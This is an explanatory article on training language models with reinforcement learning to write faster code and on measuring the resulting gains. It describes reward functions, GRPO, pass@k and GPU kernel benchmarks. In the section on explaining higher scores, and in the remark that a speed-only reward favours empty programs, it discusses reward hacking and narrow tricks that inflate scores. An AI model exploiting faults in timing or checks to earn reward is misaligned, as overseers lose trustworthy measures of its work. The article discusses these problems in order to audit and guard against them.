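# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models for performance engineering, and how the gains are measured

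## How a model is trained to write faster code, and what a higher score can mean

Performance engineering means changing a program so that it gives the same results with less time, memory or energy. Specialists have long done this by hand. Language models, the AI systems that write text and code, now do some of it too, and reinforcement learning is one way to make them better at it. The model writes a program, a machine runs and times it, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that were correct and fast. Models trained this way often score higher on tests of code speed, but the higher scores are hard to interpret because a badly timed test can raise a score just as a gain in skill can.

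### One loop made faster

Matrix multiplication is a common teaching example. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of a performance engineering course at MIT, multiplies two square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. In the programming language C the core of the program is three nested loops:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
  for (j = 0; j < n; j++)
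    for (k = 0; k < n; k++)
      C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j];
```

On the server in the lecture, this took 1,155.77 seconds. Swapping the second and third lines, so that j changes fastest, cut the time to 177.68 seconds. Every entry of the result still adds up the same products in the same order.

The gain comes from how the program reads memory. The processor fetches data in blocks (64 bytes on this server, or eight numbers) and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast cache. The program stores each matrix row by row. In the original order, the innermost loop reads down a column of B, where neighbouring elements sit 4,096 places apart, so each step needs a new block and uses only one of its eight numbers. After the swap, the innermost loop reads along rows and uses all eight numbers in a block before it needs another. The miss rate in the last level of the cache, the share of lookups there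 that had to go on to main memory, fell from 7.7% to 1.0%.

Speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new running time, here 1,155.77 / 177.68, or 6.5×. The lecture also gives a speedup of 118× for the same program, using a Python version that took 21,042 seconds as the baseline. Both figures are correct, so a speedup means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

### Compilers, assembly and GPU kernels

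Python is slow here because an interpreter executes its statements while the program runs. For C, a compiler translates the source code into machine instructions ahead of time. Assembly is the human-readable notation for those instructions. A modern compiler also rewrites the code to make it faster, in a series of transformations called passes, and the optimisation level selects which passes run. With Clang, the compiler in the lecture, the swapped loop took 177.54 seconds at -O0 (no optimisation), 66.24 at -O1, 54.63 at -O2 and 55.58 at -O3, so the highest level was slightly slower than -O2.

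A reported speedup depends on which of these optimisation levels was used to compile the baseline. In GCC, another widely used compiler, -O3 adds several optimisations to those in -O2. GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* lists loop interchange among them, the same kind of swap that the lecture makes by hand. The lecture's 6.5× compares two programs compiled without optimisation. If the baseline were built with gcc -O3, the compiler might already have made the swap, and the programmer's gain could disappear. GCC's *Optimization Levels* describes -O0 as a very unusual choice for production code when execution time is a concern, so measuring against an unoptimised baseline exaggerates the gain.

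A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that carries out many simple operations at once. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* defines a kernel as a function that runs on the GPU and that the host, the ordinary processor, can invoke; many parallel threads run it together. A large share of the research on training models to write faster code has focused on kernels because faster kernels save money. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, that a few kernels, such as those for matrix multiplication, dominate the running time of large language models, and that a system's cost often depends more on the quality of its kernels than on the peak speed of its hardware. Good kernels are also hard to reuse, because programmers fit them closely to one chip and one kind of workload.

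### Why the field suits reinforcement learning

Much of performance engineering is trial and error, even for experts. Later in the lecture, Leiserson cuts the matrices into square tiles that fit in the cache, and he advises finding the best tile size by experiment. The code ran in 2.49 seconds with tiles 16 wide, 1.74 seconds with tiles 32 wide, and 2.33 seconds with tiles 64 wide.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and each one needs a score, so scoring must be quick. A computer can score a program by running it, checking its output against the expected output, and timing it. Nobody has to know the best answer beforehand, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, needs someone to have produced the fast program first. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) argues for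 judging code by tests because many different programs can do the same job as a reference solution, so comparing texts will mark some good programs as bad. This argument is even stronger for speed, where the aim is a program that differs from the reference.

CodeRL (2022) based its reward on unit tests, which are small checks that a program returns the expected output. PIE (2024) trained a model to write faster code using pairs of slow and fast programs. Several groups have since made running time part of the reward, including Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. Training in which a program scores each attempt is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and its standard form rewards only correctness.

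### One training step

Suppose the task is to make the triple loop above faster. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete attempts, called rollouts. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Chambon and colleagues use 16 rollouts per task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use eight per task, on 16 tasks at a time.

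A harness, the software around the model, then runs each attempt in an isolated environment, checks its output against the tests and records how long it took. A reward function turns these results into one number. A simple reward function gives zero for a wrong program and the speedup for a correct one.

The next step is to decide which attempts deserve encouragement. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it and compares the attempts at one task with each other. Because an attempt's value then depends entirely on its peers, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO often needs many more samples per task. The advantage of attempt i, with reward rᵢ, is

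Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes four attempts. Three are wrong, and one is correct and twice as fast as the baseline. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 2, with a mean of 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives −0.5 for each wrong attempt and +1.5 for the correct one. Dividing by the standard deviation, √0.75 or about 0.87, gives −0.58 for each wrong attempt and +1.73 for the correct one.

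Finally, the procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Every token in an attempt inherits that attempt's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the fourth attempt more probable and those of the other three less so. A limit keeps the update small by removing any benefit from moving a token's probability beyond a set fraction in the favoured direction. This way of assigning credit is crude, because a pointless comment in the winning program is reinforced as much as the line that swapped the loops. The useful parts stand out from the accidental ones only over many groups. The main runs of Chambon and colleagues repeat the step 10,000 times, or about 30 passes over a set of some 1,000 problems.

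### The quarrel over the standard deviation

When the reward is speed, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between programs. If the fourth program had been 20 times as fast as the baseline instead of twice as fast, the divided advantages would still be −0.58 and +1.73. They would also be the same for four copies of one correct program with measured speedups of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02. A 2% timing variation then has as much influence on the model as a real doubling of speed.

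Chambon and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, partly so that a single timing fluctuation does not outweigh tasks on which the attempts show a real variety of approaches. Dividing also causes a problem with pass/fail rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed the change, calls it a difficulty bias, because a task's weight depends on how evenly its attempts split between passes and failures. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts that split seven to one. Dividing multiplies their raw advantages by about 3, compared with 2 for a four-four split, so tasks with nearly uniform results gain weight relative to tasks with evenly split results.

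A reasonable argument for keeping the division is that a group with one success among many failures may be where the model has the most to learn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the lower weight on such groups as a drawback of dropping it. Mehta and colleagues keep the division, in a close relative of GRPO. For rewards based on running time, the case for dropping it seems stronger, because timing produces small, meaningless differences and a pass/fail test mostly does not.

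The original formula also has a length bias. It averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token in a wrong attempt gets a smaller penalty when the attempt is long. Chambon and colleagues divide by a fixed 32,768 tokens instead.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Under a pass/fail reward this happens whenever all attempts fail or all succeed. For a task on which each attempt succeeds with probability q, and a group of G attempts, Mehta and colleagues give the chance as

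q^G + (1 − q)^G

When training scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts and a success rate of 10%, the chance of this is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%. The chance is 66% at a success rate of 5% and under 1% at 50%. The model therefore learns least, per hour of computing, from the tasks it fails most often.

Requiring speed makes this problem worse, because fewer attempts are both correct and fast. When Chambon and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with pass/fail rewards that required both, 40–50% of groups could carry no signal early in training. Sampling 16 attempts per task instead of eight reduces the 43% to 19%, but doubles the computation. The speed requirement can also help, as it did with their stronger model, CWM 32B, which solved many of the easy problems every time. Requiring speed made some of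 those attempts fail while others still passed, so the model wasted fewer batches of attempts than under standard RLVR.

The other remedy is partial credit. Mehta and colleagues reward each attempt with the fraction of requested checks it passes, so 3 out of 12 earns 0.25, but they give zero to any attempt that breaks something that worked before. Attempts in a group can then be ranked even when none of them fully succeeds. Rewarding speed seems to give partial credit automatically because running time is continuous, but rewarding small differences in time also lets measurement noise into the reward.

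### Counting successes: pass@k

After training, researchers usually report how often the model succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k attempts and look, but the result jumps about from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the m successes, and compute for each task

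pass@k = 1 − C(n−m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success.

If 2 of 20 samples succeed, pass@1 is 1 − 18/20 = 0.10, and pass@10 is 1 − C(18, 10)/C(20, 10) = 1 − 43,758/184,756, or about 0.76. This formula, from Chen and colleagues, is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws. They show that a simpler estimate, which treats 0.10 as the true success rate and computes 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, is too low on average.

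The same twenty samples can therefore give a score of 10% or 76%. The higher score assumes that someone can pick out the good attempt, which is a fair assumption in performance engineering when tests and reliable timing are available. Researchers disagree about what it means when training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k.

The definition of a successful attempt can include speed as well as correctness. Chambon and colleagues compute pass@k by counting an attempt only if it is correct and its speed ranks within a given top percentage of human solutions to the same problem. After standard RLVR, Qwen 2.5 7B had a pass@1 of 43.5% for correctness alone and 18.0% when the program also had to rank in the faster half of human solutions. Work on kernels often uses fast_p, the share of attempts that are correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline.

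### Four explanations of a higher score

If one of these numbers goes up after training, four different things could have happened, and comparing only the numbers from before and after training isn't enough to distinguish them.

The gain may be a false speedup, caused by a fault in timing or checking. PIE reported an apparent speedup of 1.91× between identical programs, which Chambon and colleagues cite as a warning about raw timing on small tests. That result came from timing noise rather than cheating, but if training rewards such faults, the model can learn to seek them. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring procedure without doing the intended work. To rule out false speedups, an auditor can rerun the code on an otherwise idle machine with fresh inputs, and time the baseline against itself to see how large a speedup the setup reports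 when the code hasn't changed.

Checking the timing measurements will not reveal whether a model recalled its answer, because a fast program copied from memory really is fast. Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 problems in their benchmark by hand because solutions to many existing problems were already public. More than ten public code repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, and some of those problems were part of another benchmark, APPS. One way to test for this kind of leak is to check whether the score drops on problems newer than the model's training data. A controlled experiment that trains two copies of one model with different rewards also gives some protection, because both copies start with the same memorized solutions. This protection is partial, since a reward for speed could teach a model to retrieve the fastest solution it remembers.

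A higher score can also come from a narrow trick, a change that really speeds code up but only in one kind of task. Chambon and colleagues compared the best programs of their speed-trained CWM 32B with those of the same model after standard RLVR, and had another language model classify why the faster program in each pair was faster. In 47% of the 174 pairs it could classify, the speed-trained model's program was faster because of quicker input and output. That helps in a contest, where a program reads its data as text, but not in a library function that receives its data in memory. Their trained models also tended to remove class wrappers and other interface code, which saves a little time, but some test harnesses need that code. Researchers can expose such tricks with transfer experiments, in which they change the task, the programming language, the hardware or the harness.

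The remaining possibility is transferable skill, meaning ability that still shows after such a change. In 13% of the classified pairs, the speed-trained model won with a program of better complexity, one whose running time grows more slowly as the input grows. Such gains look more likely to carry over than faster input does, but the model that classified the pairs picked out the faster program only 68% of the time. (The researchers discarded the pairs it most often got wrong, and in a manual review they agreed with 94.8% of its complexity labels.) The comparison also covers only Python contest problems, so it cannot establish transfer. Testing a model under new conditions can provide evidence of skill if the gain persists, or evidence against it if the gain disappears. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks, then tested it on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software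 projects, using a harness absent from training. It completed 5 of the 20 projects, up from 1 before training. Twenty projects is a small sample, and making algorithms faster is only one of several kinds of work in the benchmark.

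## Experiments on turning running time into a reward

The simplest way to train for speed is to add a reward for shorter running time to the correctness reward. Chambon and colleagues tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, using the tests supplied with their contest problems. After training, 18.0% or 18.9% of the model's programs were correct and in the faster half of human solutions, depending on the formula that turned seconds into reward. Standard RLVR, without the speed reward, reached 18.0%. In the rest of the study, they look for the causes of this failure and fix them one at a time. The main runs all use the same training problems and number of steps, so differences in the final scores come mostly from the tests and the reward.

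### Tests that are too short to time

The problems come from DeepMind Code Contests, a public collection of programming-contest problems with human submissions. Its tests are designed to catch wrong answers and are very small. The median private test has 24 characters of input and output combined. Correct human solutions take 0.088 seconds per test on average, and 95% of the times are under 0.145 seconds.

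Chambon and colleagues model the error in a measured time as

measured time = true time × (1 + proportional error) + fixed error

The fixed error comes from sources such as delays in scheduling and starting a program, and it distorts short tests the most. A delay of 0.05 seconds adds 57% to a test that takes 0.088 seconds, but less than 2% to one that takes 3 seconds. In simulations of pairs of programs where one was 20% slower on average, with fixed errors of around 0.1 seconds on short tests, a time limit identified the faster program only about 55% of the time. Choosing the program that was faster on more tests worked better, because errors on separate tests partly cancel out.

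To address this, the researchers made bigger tests. They had a language model write small programs that generate inputs, then ran human solutions already known to be correct to get the outputs. Each generator produced 15 inputs, and the researchers kept the set only if at least two human solutions gave the same outputs for all 15. One round targeted small and unusual inputs, to catch wrong programs (the correctness tests), and another targeted inputs near the largest size each problem allows, to separate fast programs from slow ones (the optimisation tests).

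Better correctness tests also matter when measuring speed, since a program may be fast because it wrongly skips part of the work. In a sample of 257 problems, the new tests reduced the average share of wrong human submissions that passed every test from 8.3% to 2.1%. They also rejected some programs that had counted as correct, in some cases because the generated input broke the problem's rules. The researchers therefore discarded tests that too many correct solutions failed, and whole problems where the new and earlier verdicts still differed too often.

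The optimisation tests take 0.334 seconds on average, and the slowest 1% take more than 3.7 seconds. Some problems are still poorly suited to timing because all their valid inputs take about the same time to run. The researchers kept a problem only if the middle half of its test times spanned at least 30% of the median time. This rule and the earlier filters left 1,302 of the original 12,275 problems, which they split into 1,000 for training and 302 for testing.

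They also tested this last filter by training on 1,000 problems that had failed it. When the reward was for ranking in the fastest 30% of human solutions, switching to these problems lowered the share of programs that were both correct and that fast from 16.1% to 9.1% after 5,000 steps. When the reward was for correctness alone, the share fell only from 9.3% to 8.3%. The rejected problems were therefore usable for teaching correctness, but speed rankings on them mostly reflected noise.

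### The same program, timed twice

Longer tests do not help if the timings are unreliable. In the researchers' original setup, programs ran on the same machines that were generating the model's text and managing the training run. To check the timings, they reran unchanged programs 425 times on 23 problems and ranked each run against stored times for human solutions. The best and worst ranks of the same code on the same tests differed by 41.2 percentile points on average. This is the full range across reruns, so it overstates the typical error; the standard deviation was about 11 points. However, the reruns were done without the extra load of a training run, so the errors during training may have been larger.

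An error of 11 points can decide the reward of any program near a threshold such as the top 30%. It can also reverse a comparison between models. Under a limit of 0.1 seconds per test, a 7B model without speed training scored 14.1% on the local machines, and one with it scored 11.2%. On isolated machines, the same programs scored 0.28% and 0.56%, although scores this close to zero are weak evidence about either model. The researchers also tried to convert local times into isolated ones, but on 36,660 pairs of measurements, their formulas predicted worse than guessing the average.

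They moved all timing to a separate cluster of ordinary processors, where each program ran in isolation with 1 GB of memory and a limit of 10 seconds per test. Times on the cluster still drifted as its load and software changed, which matters because the human solutions had been timed earlier. The correction is a straight line:

adjusted human time = a × stored human time + b

The researchers fit a and b by rerunning human solutions under current conditions. This raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh times from 0.54 to 0.96 (1 means an identical order). After testing 17 ways of turning many test times into one rank, they chose a method based on averages. Under this method, a program's rank varied by about 3 points between repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

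### The p_τ score

These rankings also supply the study's main score. For each optimisation test, the researchers find where the model's program would place among the human solutions. They average these places over the tests, then see where the average falls among the humans' own averages. The result, q, runs from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest. A program counts as a success at p_τ if

it is correct, and q ≤ τ/100

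At p50, a program must be correct and rank within the fastest 50% of human solutions, and at p30 within the fastest 30%. At p100 there is no speed requirement, so the score measures only correctness. The researchers sample 20 programs per problem and use the number that succeed to calculate pass@k with the usual formula.

A p_τ score, like a speedup, depends on the baseline, since the fastest 30% is harder to reach where the human programmers were better. A rise at p50 can also come from the model writing more correct programs, without any of them being faster, so it should be compared with p100.

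### Three places to ask for speed

Choosing tests by running time can build speed into the reward before a program runs. Training Qwen 2.5 7B with only the tests that human solutions finish in under 2 seconds on average, and with a matching time limit, brought it to 29.2% at p50. Keeping only the tests under 0.1 seconds gave 20.2%, no better than training for correctness on the improved tests.

Training can also encourage speed by cutting programs off during the run. A flat limit of 0.5 seconds per test gave 29.4%, while a limit of 2 seconds gave 22.1%. Setting a separate limit for each test, based on the human times for that test, lowered correctness by 17–27% in relative terms. It also left so many groups of attempts with identical rewards that the researchers stopped these runs halfway.

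The third option is to let the program finish, then rank its running time against human solutions. Rewarding programs that ranked in the fastest 30% gave 31.3% at p50, the best result of all, while rewarding those in the fastest 80% gave 22.9%. The best settings for the three approaches are about two points apart, but a loose and a strict version of the same approach can differ by eight or nine. The strictness of the speed requirement seems to have mattered more than the stage at which it was applied.

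One run of the 7B model occupied eight GPU servers for about a day, so trying every combination would have taken a lot of compute. Before training anything, the researchers scored human solutions of varying quality with each candidate reward and checked how consistently better solutions earned more. Rewards that did better on this check tended to produce models that scored higher at p30 (a rank correlation of 0.79).

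### How much came from the tests and how much from the reward

The table gives pass@1 in per cent on the 302 test problems, after 10,000 steps of training with Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Training | p100 | p50 | p30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLVR | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Better tests, reward for correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Reward for shorter running time, on the optimisation tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
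| Pass/fail reward: correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

At p50 the total gain is 13.3 points. Better tests with an unchanged reward add 2.6 points, and the new reward adds the other 10.7, or about four fifths of the total. This split understates the tests' contribution. The experiment with the rejected problems showed that a ranking reward needs tests with a spread of running times, so much of the 10.7 points depends on both changes together.

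Rewarding raw running time did little, even with good tests. Compared with training for correctness on the same tests, it added 1.1 points at p50 and lowered correctness by 3.8 points. One weakness of this reward is that half a second may be excellent on one problem and poor on another, whereas a rank among human solutions means the same on both.

The results held on larger models. CWM 32B, a code model from Meta, scored 30.7% at p50 under standard RLVR, 35.6% with better tests and 50.4% with the top-30% reward. Its correctness barely changed, from 69.8% to 70.2%. Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 21.1% to 28.7% and then 39.6% at p50 in the same three setups. Better tests alone raised its correctness from 54.8% to 60.0%, but the top-30% reward lowered it to 55.7%. Chambon and colleagues describe correctness as preserved, which is true relative to standard RLVR but not relative to better tests alone.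 A variant that gave partial reward to slow but correct programs kept correctness at 59.6% and still reached 36.3% at p50.

Standard RLVR improved correctness without making programs faster. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, Qwen 2.5 32B's correctness under standard RLVR rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, while its p50 score fell from 22.2% to 21.1%. With the top-30% reward, its p50 score rose from 23.4% to 39.6% over the same steps.

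The winning reward and the p_τ score both rank programs against human solutions, but two results suggest that the model did not just learn to suit this one measure. The reward based on tests of under 2 seconds involves no ranking during training, yet it came within about two points of the winning reward at p50. The researchers also scored the 7B models in 60 ways, including fixed time limits and different selections of tests, and the top-30% model was within one point of the best in 52 of them.

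### Why adding speed to correctness can backfire

Suppose a reward gives half a point for correctness and half a point for speed. Of four attempts at a problem, one is correct but slow, two are fast but wrong, and one is slow and wrong. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.375. The first three attempts each have an advantage of +0.125, so training encourages the two fast but wrong programs as strongly as the correct one.

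Qwen 2.5 7B lost much of its correctness under a reward of this kind. With the top-30% ranking it scored 35.8% at p100 and 25.4% at p50, against 46.2% and 31.3% when a program had to be both correct and fast to earn any reward. Training on correctness and speed as two separate tasks scored lower still, at 30.3% and 21.8%. Rewarding speed alone scored 0.0% at every level, probably because an empty program finishes sooner than any useful one and such a reward doesn't penalize it.

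Two reward schemes keep wrong programs from earning credit for speed. The strict one, which did best at p50, gives +1 to a program that is correct and fast enough and −1 to everything else. But all four attempts in the example above would earn −1, so the model would learn nothing from them. The gentler scheme gives −1 to wrong programs, an intermediate reward to slow correct ones and the full reward to fast correct ones. It balanced the two aims slightly differently, reaching 47.6% at p100 and 29.8% at p50.

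Replacing the coarse reward with one that varied smoothly with a correct program's rank lowered the p50 score from 29.8% to 24.3%. The researchers think the coarse reward works better because it filters out small timing errors before they reach the model. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it separately.

The harm from adding the two rewards also depends on the model. CWM 32B scored 68.3% at p100 and 49.9% at p50 with an additive reward, close to its best results. It already solved about 70% of the problems, so it probably produced fewer fast but incorrect programs for the reward to reinforce.

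### Changes to the training algorithm

Speed rewards are rarer and noisier than correctness rewards, so Chambon and colleagues also adjusted GRPO. They dropped the division by the standard deviation and the penalty's dependence on length, and used larger batches of attempts for each update to average out more of the noise. Across their speed-aware settings, larger batches improved correctness by 10–25% in relative terms, and p30 scores by up to 60%.

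Some GPUs generate attempts while others update the model, so an attempt can wait in a queue while conditions on the timing cluster change. To limit the use of outdated measurements, the researchers also discarded attempts more than 30 steps old, which improved scores by about 5%, and never reused attempts from earlier in training. Standard RLVR used the same adjusted algorithm, so these changes cannot explain its lower scores in the table.

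Training with the optimisation tests took about 25% longer than standard RLVR, mainly because there were more programs to run. To make up for this, the researchers stopped the speed-trained 7B model at 7,000 steps. It still scored 17.6% at p30, against 7.7% for standard RLVR after 10,000 steps.

### How certain the gains are

Repeating a training run with the same settings gives a somewhat different score each time. Chambon and colleagues put the 95% margin for one run at ±1.4 points at p50. The choice of test problems adds more uncertainty, about ±4.3 points for CWM 32B, because 302 problems are a small sample of all the problems one might have used. For a difference between two runs, the margins combine to

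√(2 × 1.4² + 4.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

CWM 32B's gain of 14.8 points over training with better tests alone is about three times this margin. If the margin is similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, its gain of 10.7 points from the reward is also reliable, but its gain of 2.6 points from better tests may not hold beyond these 302 problems. The results also don't establish which of the top-scoring rewards is best, because the researchers compared 22 speed-aware settings on the same test problems, and the highest of 22 noisy scores is likely to be a little too high.

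Timing error is less likely than usual to explain the result, because the machines were isolated and the measurements were corrected for drift. The researchers also recalculated CWM 32B's scores as if the timing machines had been faster or slower. The order of the models mostly stayed the same but the size of the advantage changed, so the direction of the result is more dependable than its size. When the recalculation made programs look very fast, the top-30% model's relative lead at p50 over the model trained with better tests alone shrank from about 42% to about 7%.

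All of this evidence comes from single-file Python programs of one kind, apart from a check on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems. The training set is also small, with some 1,000 problems repeated about 30 times, whereas CWM's developers used 81,000 problems for their own reinforcement learning. Chambon and colleagues expect more problems to increase the gains, but they did not test this. The ranking reward is also limited in practice because it needs a pool of human solutions to the same task, which most software lacks.

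### Afterburner: improving a program over several rounds

In the experiments described so far, the model writes a program once, without seeing how fast it runs. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to improve programs in rounds. In each round, the model receives a problem, an existing solution and that solution's measured time and memory use, and it writes a new version. If the new version is better, it becomes the starting point for the next round. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B with GRPO on 984 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and tested it on 300 others.

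Their reward adds three parts:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × efficiency

The format part is 1 or −1. The correctness part depends on both the starting program and the new one: 1 for repairing a broken program, 0.5 for keeping a working one working, −0.5 for leaving a broken one broken, and −1 for breaking a working one. The efficiency part is tanh((old − new) / old), where old and new are the values measured for the two programs, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

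A correctly formatted answer that keeps a working program correct and halves its running time gets a reward of 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.14 = 0.59. The reward is 0.45 if the speed doesn't change and −0.3 if the answer breaks the program. The efficiency part is zero whenever the new program fails, however fast it runs, so this additive reward avoids the fault in the example of the four attempts.

After ten rounds, 61.7% of the model's programs were correct, and on average they ranked ahead of 45.2% of human solutions in running time. The untrained model scored 28.0% and 12.4%, but in a single try, so the difference reflects both training and extra rounds. A copy trained by SFT on pairs of slow and fast programs is a fairer comparison, and it scored 48.7% and 26.8% after ten rounds. But the training method was not the only difference between the two copies, because the reinforcement-learning copy was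 first trained on 2,071 answers written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. It also relied on feedback during testing, and without the measurements its correctness after four rounds dropped from 57.0% to 52.5%.

Chambon and colleagues criticise the method because training raised the share of programs slower than every human solution from 0.33% to 7.33%. Part of that rise is harmless, because the share of programs that failed fell from 72% to 38%, and some that used to fail now work slowly. But among correct programs alone, the share slower than every human solution still rose from about 1% to 12%. The share faster than all of them also rose, from about 2% to 13%, so the correct programs became more varied in speed.

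The two groups also disagree about noise. Du and colleagues argue that moderate timing noise helps GRPO because it keeps the rewards in a group from being identical. But differences caused by noise don't show which program is better, and dividing by the standard deviation, as Du and colleagues do, can enlarge them. The results of Chambon and colleagues, where coarser rewards did better than smooth ones, suggest the opposite, although no experiment has compared the two positions directly.

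### PerfCoder: training the planner and leaving the programmer alone

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PerfCoder*, used running time to train a model that gives advice. A 1.5-billion-parameter planner reads a slow C++ program and lists ways to speed it up, such as faster input or a better data structure. A separate 32-billion-parameter model then follows the list to rewrite the program. Reinforcement learning changes only the planner, on the reasoning that a small model can learn to spot good optimisations even if it lacks the skill to carry them out.

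The planner had already learned from 5,000 pairs of slow and fast programs, with descriptions of the changes between them. During reinforcement learning it wrote four plans for each program, and each plan earned a reward according to the result:

- −100 if the rewritten program did not compile
- −1 if it was slower than the original
- the square of the speedup otherwise, so 2× earns 4 and 4× earns 16

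Squaring favours large gains, but the penalty for a failed compilation can outweigh this effect. If three plans lead to speedups of 2×, 2× and 4× and the fourth leads to a program that does not compile, the advantages are about +0.5, +0.5, +0.7 and −1.7. The planner then learns mainly to avoid the failure, and learns very little about preferring the 4× plan to the 2× plans.

The programs run in gem5, a simulator that gives the same time on every run, so timing noise is not a concern. On 978 test programs from the PIE benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the average speedup from 2.54× to 3.03×, with wrong programs counted as 1×. The share of programs that were correct and at least 10% faster rose from 43.1% to 48.1%, but the share that were correct fell from 62.3% to 59.0%. The published reward has no penalty for a program that compiles but gives wrong answers, which may explain the drop.

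The trained planner also helped GPT-5, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2025 that it had never trained with. GPT-5's average speedup rose from 1.96× alone to 4.82× with the planner's advice, and its correctness rose from 93.7% to 98.0%. These results do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because Yang and colleagues did not report GPT-5's results with the planner as it was before that training. With the 32-billion-parameter model, that earlier planner had already produced most of the gain.

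## Training runs on GPU kernels

Contest problems come with many human solutions to rank a model's program against, but few GPU kernels do. In kernel training, the model instead receives a working program in PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks, and must write a kernel that produces the same output faster. A grader runs both programs on the same random inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance, and times them. Because the PyTorch program provides both the expected output and the baseline time, almost any PyTorch program can become a training task.

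Most studies test their models on KernelBench, a set of 250 such tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks. Models write their kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or in Triton, a language closer to Python that leaves more of the low-level detail to a compiler. The baseline is usually PyTorch's default "eager" mode, which runs one operation after another. Some studies also compare against torch.compile, which optimises the whole program first.

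One Level 1 task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one, each with 4,096 rows and columns. The PyTorch program builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and does about 69 billion multiplications. A kernel can get the same result by multiplying each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which takes about 17 million multiplications. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, report a 64× speedup from this change.

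Few tasks have such an easy shortcut, and gains more often come from fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to the GPU's main memory and read back. Matrix multiplications and convolutions are harder to speed up because PyTorch passes them to NVIDIA's highly tuned libraries.

### Credit for early attempts

Engineers usually write a kernel, run it, read the errors or timings, and revise. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) built this cycle into the training of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one scored zero.

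The model first trained on single attempts, and the reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. Many kernels received no reward because of a single syntax error. In the main run, the model had four turns per task and received the error message or speedup after each one. Each task had 16 separate conversations, which produced 64 kernels, and training compared each kernel's reward with those of the other 63.

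A slow or broken kernel can still be a useful step towards a fast one, so each turn also earns part of the score of later turns:

credit for turn t = score(t) + 0.4 × score(t+1) + 0.4² × score(t+2) + …

One test task combined a 3D convolution with three lighter operations. The trained model, Kevin, reached 1.06× on its first turn, failed to compile on the second, reached 0.61× on the third after reordering its loops, and got the order right on the fourth, for 1.19×. Under the training formula, these four turns would earn 1.60, 0.60, 1.51 and 1.49. The failed turn earns something because better kernels followed it, and the slow third turn earns as much as the fourth. (On turn 7 the model fixed the convolution's size in advance, which let the compiler unroll the loops, and reached 1.93×.)

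Baronio and colleagues first tried two simpler rules. Scoring each turn only on its own kernel gave no credit to useful early steps, and giving every turn the best score in the conversation ignored what each turn had contributed. They also tried crediting a turn with the best later score instead of the sum. This did better over a few turns with a discount of 0.8, but the sum with a discount of 0.4 did best over eight.

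The researchers trained Kevin on 180 KernelBench tasks, 90 each from Levels 1 and 2, and tested it on 100 others, made up of the 20 left over from those levels and 80 new ones. They made each new task by drawing one computationally intensive operation and two to five others from the list used to build Level 2, then having Gemini 2.5 Flash write the program. They rejected any program whose sequence of operations already appeared in Level 1 or 2. Kevin therefore could not pass by repeating a kernel from its training, but the test used the same basic operations. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *CUDA Agent* that part of the gain may be adaptation to this benchmark, and the test cannot rule that out.

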